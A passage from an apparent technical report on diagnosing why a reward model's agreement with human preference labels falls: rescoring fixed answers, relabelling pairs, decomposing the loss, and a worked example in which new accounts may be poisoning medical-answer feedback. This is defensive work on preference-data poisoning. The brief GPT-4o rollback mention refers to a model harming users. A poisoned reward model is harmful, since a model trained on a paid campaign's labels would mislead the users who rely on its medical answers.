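| Case | Stayed the same | Changed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | The models, and in some tests the voter | The date | Whether prompts had become harder |
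| Anchors for an LLM judge | The answers and their human labels | The judge | Whether people had changed |
| Translated summaries | The reward model and the labels | The language | Whether translation had spoiled good summaries |
| The GPT-4o update | The users | The reward signals, memory and training data | How much each change contributed |
| False data in streams | The genuine data | The inserted items | Whether a sincere minority would look the same |

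If something is held fixed, a change in it can't have caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues held the models fixed but not the prompts, while *Who Drifted* held both the texts and the human labels fixed. An operator who saves prompts, answers, labels and scores can combine the two designs.

### Four checks

The procedure below combines steps that have precedents, but the combination is original to this report, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole on a deployed reward model.

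1. Rescore a fixed set of saved answers with the current reward model, as with the anchors for an LLM judge.
2. Have current raters relabel a fixed set of preference pairs.
3. Have the same raters label a random sample of new pairs.
4. Compare the incoming labels by source, such as account, contractor and date.

The operator should recruit the raters for the relabelling and the random sample separately from the accounts that send in feedback. Otherwise, an attacker could also take part in the checks. The table shows the result to expect from each cause acting alone. In the table, "same labels" allows for ordinary inconsistency.

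| Cause | Rescore fixed items | Relabel fixed items | Label new items | Compare sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed | Same scores | Same labels | Agreement falls if the new mix is harder | All sources disagree more on the same kinds of item |
| People changed | Same scores | Value change: preferences shift. Standard change: raters reject more answers but rank them as before | Value change: agreement falls even on familiar items. Standard change: agreement on pairs holds | Independent groups shift together |
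| Model or software changed | Different scores | Same labels | Agreement usually falls | All sources disagree more from the same date |
| Feedback poisoned | Same scores until retraining | Same labels from trusted raters | Trusted raters agree with the model as before | Only some accounts, topics or dates stand out |

The operator should start by rescoring and comparing sources, because neither requires new labels. If the scores have changed, they should repair the scorer before continuing, because the agreement rates depend on it.

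Some combinations remain ambiguous:

- If labels on the fixed pairs hold but agreement falls on a topic they don't cover, the topic may be hard for the reward model, or people may have changed their minds about it. No old labels exist to settle the matter.
- If preferences on the fixed pairs shift in every group, people's values may have changed, but new instructions given to all the raters would have the same effect.
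- If preferences shift in only one group, it may be a community with new wants or a coordinated campaign.
- If the average shifts but no individual rater does, the mix of raters has changed. Chen and colleagues cite research on product reviews in which early buyers liked a product more than later ones, so its average rating fell without anyone changing their mind.

An apparent change in users' questions may also come from a fault in the data pipeline, such as software that cuts off long prompts. In tests with simulated faults, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that separating pipeline faults from real changes in the population generally gave better estimates of a model's current performance and of the gain from a repair. Sending saved answers through the live software would expose a truncation fault, since a change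 in users cannot affect the saved answers.

### Relabelling with current raters

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests school students in the United States, already uses this check. Current scorers re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and NAEP compares the new scores with the old. A second scorer also marks 5% of current answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones, which shows how much scorers disagree within a single year. A reward-model team needs both comparisons, because a difference between years means little unless it exceeds the disagreement within a single year. NCES, the agency responsible for NAEP, says agreement varies by item and should approach 100% on a simple two-point maths question.

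People often change their preference labels when they judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. The sample is small, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Few teams know this rate for their own annotators. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 language-processing papers, of which 56 reported whether annotators gave the same label twice.

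The direction of label changes is more informative than their number. Suppose raters relabel 400 pairs of one long and one short answer, and 120 labels change. If the raters' preferences are the same as before, switches from long to short should be about as common as switches from short to long, however careless the raters are. A split of 60 to 60 would suggest only that the raters are inconsistent, while a split of 80 to 40, which is 3.7 standard errors from even, would suggest that their preferences have shifted.

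This reasoning fails if the operator chose the fixed pairs by their old labels. If the set contains only pairs on which the reward model and the first raters agreed, agreement starts at 100%, and rater inconsistency alone will lower it at the first relabelling. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) describes a related problem in school tests, where the design of a rescoring study could make the usual agreement statistics seriously misleading. Reweighting the results corrected the statistics' expected values.

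Even a consistent shift can have causes other than values. One is practice, which *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied by having annotators label the same texts before and after a project. New recruits help test for this cause because they have had no practice. Working conditions may be another cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes which answers raters reward. Raters under the same pressure would then shift together, and averaging their labels would not remove the effect. This is still a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers. But it means two groups of raters with the same employer and workload may not be independent. Preference data sets usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, so an operator would have to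 start keeping them before an alarm.

Repeating the question does not reveal how raters understand it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency check. Finding differences in interpretation requires asking raters what they think the criterion means, or comparing how groups answer several related questions.

### Dividing a loss between inputs and labels

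When agreement falls, inputs and labels may both have changed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give a simple way to divide the loss. For agreement rates, it is

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_reweighted) + (A_reweighted − A_new).

A_reweighted is the agreement that the old labels predict for the new mix of inputs. To calculate it, the operator gives each old pair more weight if its kind has become more common, as WATCH does. The first bracket is the loss of agreement from changed inputs, and the second is the loss from changed labels.

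Suppose a reward model's agreement with fresh labels falls from 72% to 66%. Meanwhile, medical questions grow from 20% to 40% of the pairs. In the old data, the model agreed with raters on 56% of medical pairs and 76% of the others, so the old labels predict

0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 56% = 68%.

In the new data, agreement on medical questions has fallen from 56% to 51%, while agreement on other topics is still 76%. Four points of the six-point drop in overall agreement therefore come from changes in the inputs, and two from changes in the labels.

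This division depends on the order of the steps. At the old mix, a five-point fall on a fifth of the pairs costs only one point, which leaves five for the inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare old and new labels on a shared mix that favours inputs common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the old and new frequencies of input x. In the example, 28% of the shared mix is medical. Moving from the old mix to the shared one costs 1.6 points, the changed labels cost 1.4, and moving on to the new mix costs 3.0. The operator should report the five-point fall on medical questions as well, since it does not depend on any of these choices.

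In one test by Cai and colleagues, a classifier trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the loss to changed labels and about two to changed inputs. But the researchers had deliberately left out people's education, which differs between the states and affects employment. With education included, a new model trained on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland.

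The part attributed to labels can therefore include the effects of anything missing from the recorded inputs. If the operator reweights only by topic and medical questions have also become harder, the extra difficulty will look like a change in raters. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) has the same weakness. It tests whether a credit model's decline comes from a different mix of borrowers, then from changed inputs, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself.

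Another problem with using the model's own embeddings as the inputs is that loss can be attributed to labels instead of inputs. Cai and colleagues examined an image classifier trained, like DIAL, to give old and new data similar embeddings. Its total loss was about the same as an ordinary classifier's, but 1.7 points were attributed to inputs and 5.3 to labels, compared with 7.4 and zero for the ordinary classifier.

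Like WATCH, all these calculations require old and new inputs to overlap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the change in labels is undefined for inputs that never occurred in the old data. They instead match each new input with similar old ones and compare their labels. This always produces a number, but that number depends on which inputs count as similar.

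A model tested outside its training data makes errors that can look like changed labels, according to *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026). The paper's method avoids such tests by using two classifiers that tell old data from new. Of all the measures compared in its experiments, only this method and a related one cleanly separated the two kinds of change. Singh and colleagues look for hidden losses by testing whether either kind of change has harmed any sufficiently large subgroup. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies Cai and colleagues' division to consumer panels simulated by language models.

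Any such estimate needs an error margin, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) provides one for its own, more detailed division. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new labels, the two points attributed to labels in the example would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. With 10,000 of each, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points, but collecting the new labels would take 200 days at 50 a day. Relabelling fixed medical pairs would test the suspicion faster.

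### One alarm with two endings

The operator in the example first rescores the saved answers and finds that the scores differ only by the usual rounding. That rules out the model and its software as the cause, at least for those answers, and leaves the medical labels. The fixed set contains 400 medical pairs, each with a cautious answer that refers the user to a doctor and a direct answer that gives a dose. The original raters preferred the direct answer in 45% of the pairs. Four groups now judge the same pairs, and the table shows how often each group prefers the direct answer in two hypothetical outcomes.

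| Raters | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor A's staff | 54% | 46% |
| Contractor B's staff | 56% | 44% |
| Users with older accounts | 55% | 45% |
| Users with accounts under a month old | 55% | 78% |

In the first ending, every group has moved by about ten points, or roughly three standard errors. The contractors have different managers and have not changed their instructions, so the most likely explanation is a real change in what people want from medical answers. The change may be temporary, for example if the news has carried many stories about doctor shortages. Repeating the test a month or two later would help show whether it lasts.

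In the second ending, only the recent accounts differ. They supplied a fifth of the new medical labels, and the reward model agrees with 31% of those labels, compared with 56% of everyone else's. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 31% = 51%, so the recent accounts explain the whole fall.

### When identical labels have different origins

The new accounts might belong to people hired by a company that sells medicines. They might also belong to members of a patients' association who live with long-term illnesses and already know that they should see a doctor. Bayes' rule shows why the labels may not be enough to decide:

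odds of a campaign after seeing the labels = odds before × P(labels if campaign) / P(labels if community).

If both groups would give the same labels, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. More labels make the group easier to detect, as in the calculation for 1% poisoning, but they do not explain it.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the general problem that no algorithm can tell which half of a data set is real when the other half is a shifted copy of it. An algorithm can sometimes produce a short list of answers, one of which is nearly correct, and a small verified sample can then be used to identify that one. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends this approach to some tasks in which most crowd workers are adversarial.

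These methods assume that one part of the data is real and that someone can verify a sample of it. With preference data, the result depends largely on which raters the operator treats as verified. The patients' labels look false if the operator trusts only the contractors' staff, but genuine if the operator trusts members of the association.

The operator therefore needs evidence other than the labels. Records of where the accounts came from might show an open invitation from the association or payments from a company. Shared network addresses and bursts of activity are weaker evidence, because patients at one clinic could produce both.

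Raters' explanations of their labels may also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A rater asked to justify an old label may therefore defend a choice they never made. Replacing raters with LLM judges doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the judges missed more than half of the swaps when Wu removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation.

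It would be better to interview some of the account holders again with new pairs, a few of which could have a wrong dose in the direct answer. Patients who know the drug should reject that answer, while someone paid to favour direct answers might choose it anyway. The results would support an inference but not prove it, since patients can miss an error and a careful attacker can spot one.

Even after learning who the raters are and why they voted as they did, the operator still has to judge whether their influence is legitimate. The association's members may have organised their ratings and still meant them sincerely. The operator has to decide whether a small group should change the answers everyone gets, and whether it is safe to give doses directly, since ratings cannot establish safety. If the patients want something different from other users, a personalised reward model might serve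 both. Before any alarm, the operator could record whose preferences the model should represent, which would make it harder to dismiss unwelcome opinions as data poisoning.

### Responses to each diagnosis

Until the cause is known, the operator should pause automatic retraining but keep collecting labels. In the first ending, a delay leaves the reward model about two percentage points less accurate overall than if the labels had not changed, which is probably tolerable for a few weeks. In the second ending, retraining at once could teach the model a paid campaign's preferences. The operator should also set a date for a decision, or the pause could become permanent.

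Holding back the reward model does not stop a policy from learning the reward model's errors. Until the diagnosis is complete, the operator could leave medical questions out of the policy's training or send them to human reviewers. If users are already being harmed, limiting that harm takes priority over the diagnosis, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o.

| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs have become more common | Retrain on the old pairs, weighted to the new mix |
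| New kinds of input have appeared | Label examples and add some to the fixed set |
| Standard change | Reset score cut-offs using new ratings and keep the ranking |
| Value change the operator decides to follow | Collect new labels on the affected topics and retrain |
| Different raters, instructions or working conditions | Correct the cause and relabel the affected batch |
| Changed model or software | Restore the old version and rescore what the faulty one scored |
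| Poisoning | Exclude the false labels and retrain without them if they have already entered training |
| Sincere minority | Decide whether to change the shared model or personalise it |

Cai and colleagues' census tests show why the two kinds of input change need different remedies. When their training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting it raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight, so they had to add data from people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

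After a value change, labels on unaffected topics remain useful. In the example, the operator would replace the medical labels and keep the rest, then test the retrained model on relabelled medical pairs held out from training. After a software fault, the operator should also find out where the wrong scores were used. If they were used to select answers for the policy's training data, restoring the reward model will not remove those answers, and the policy may need retraining too.
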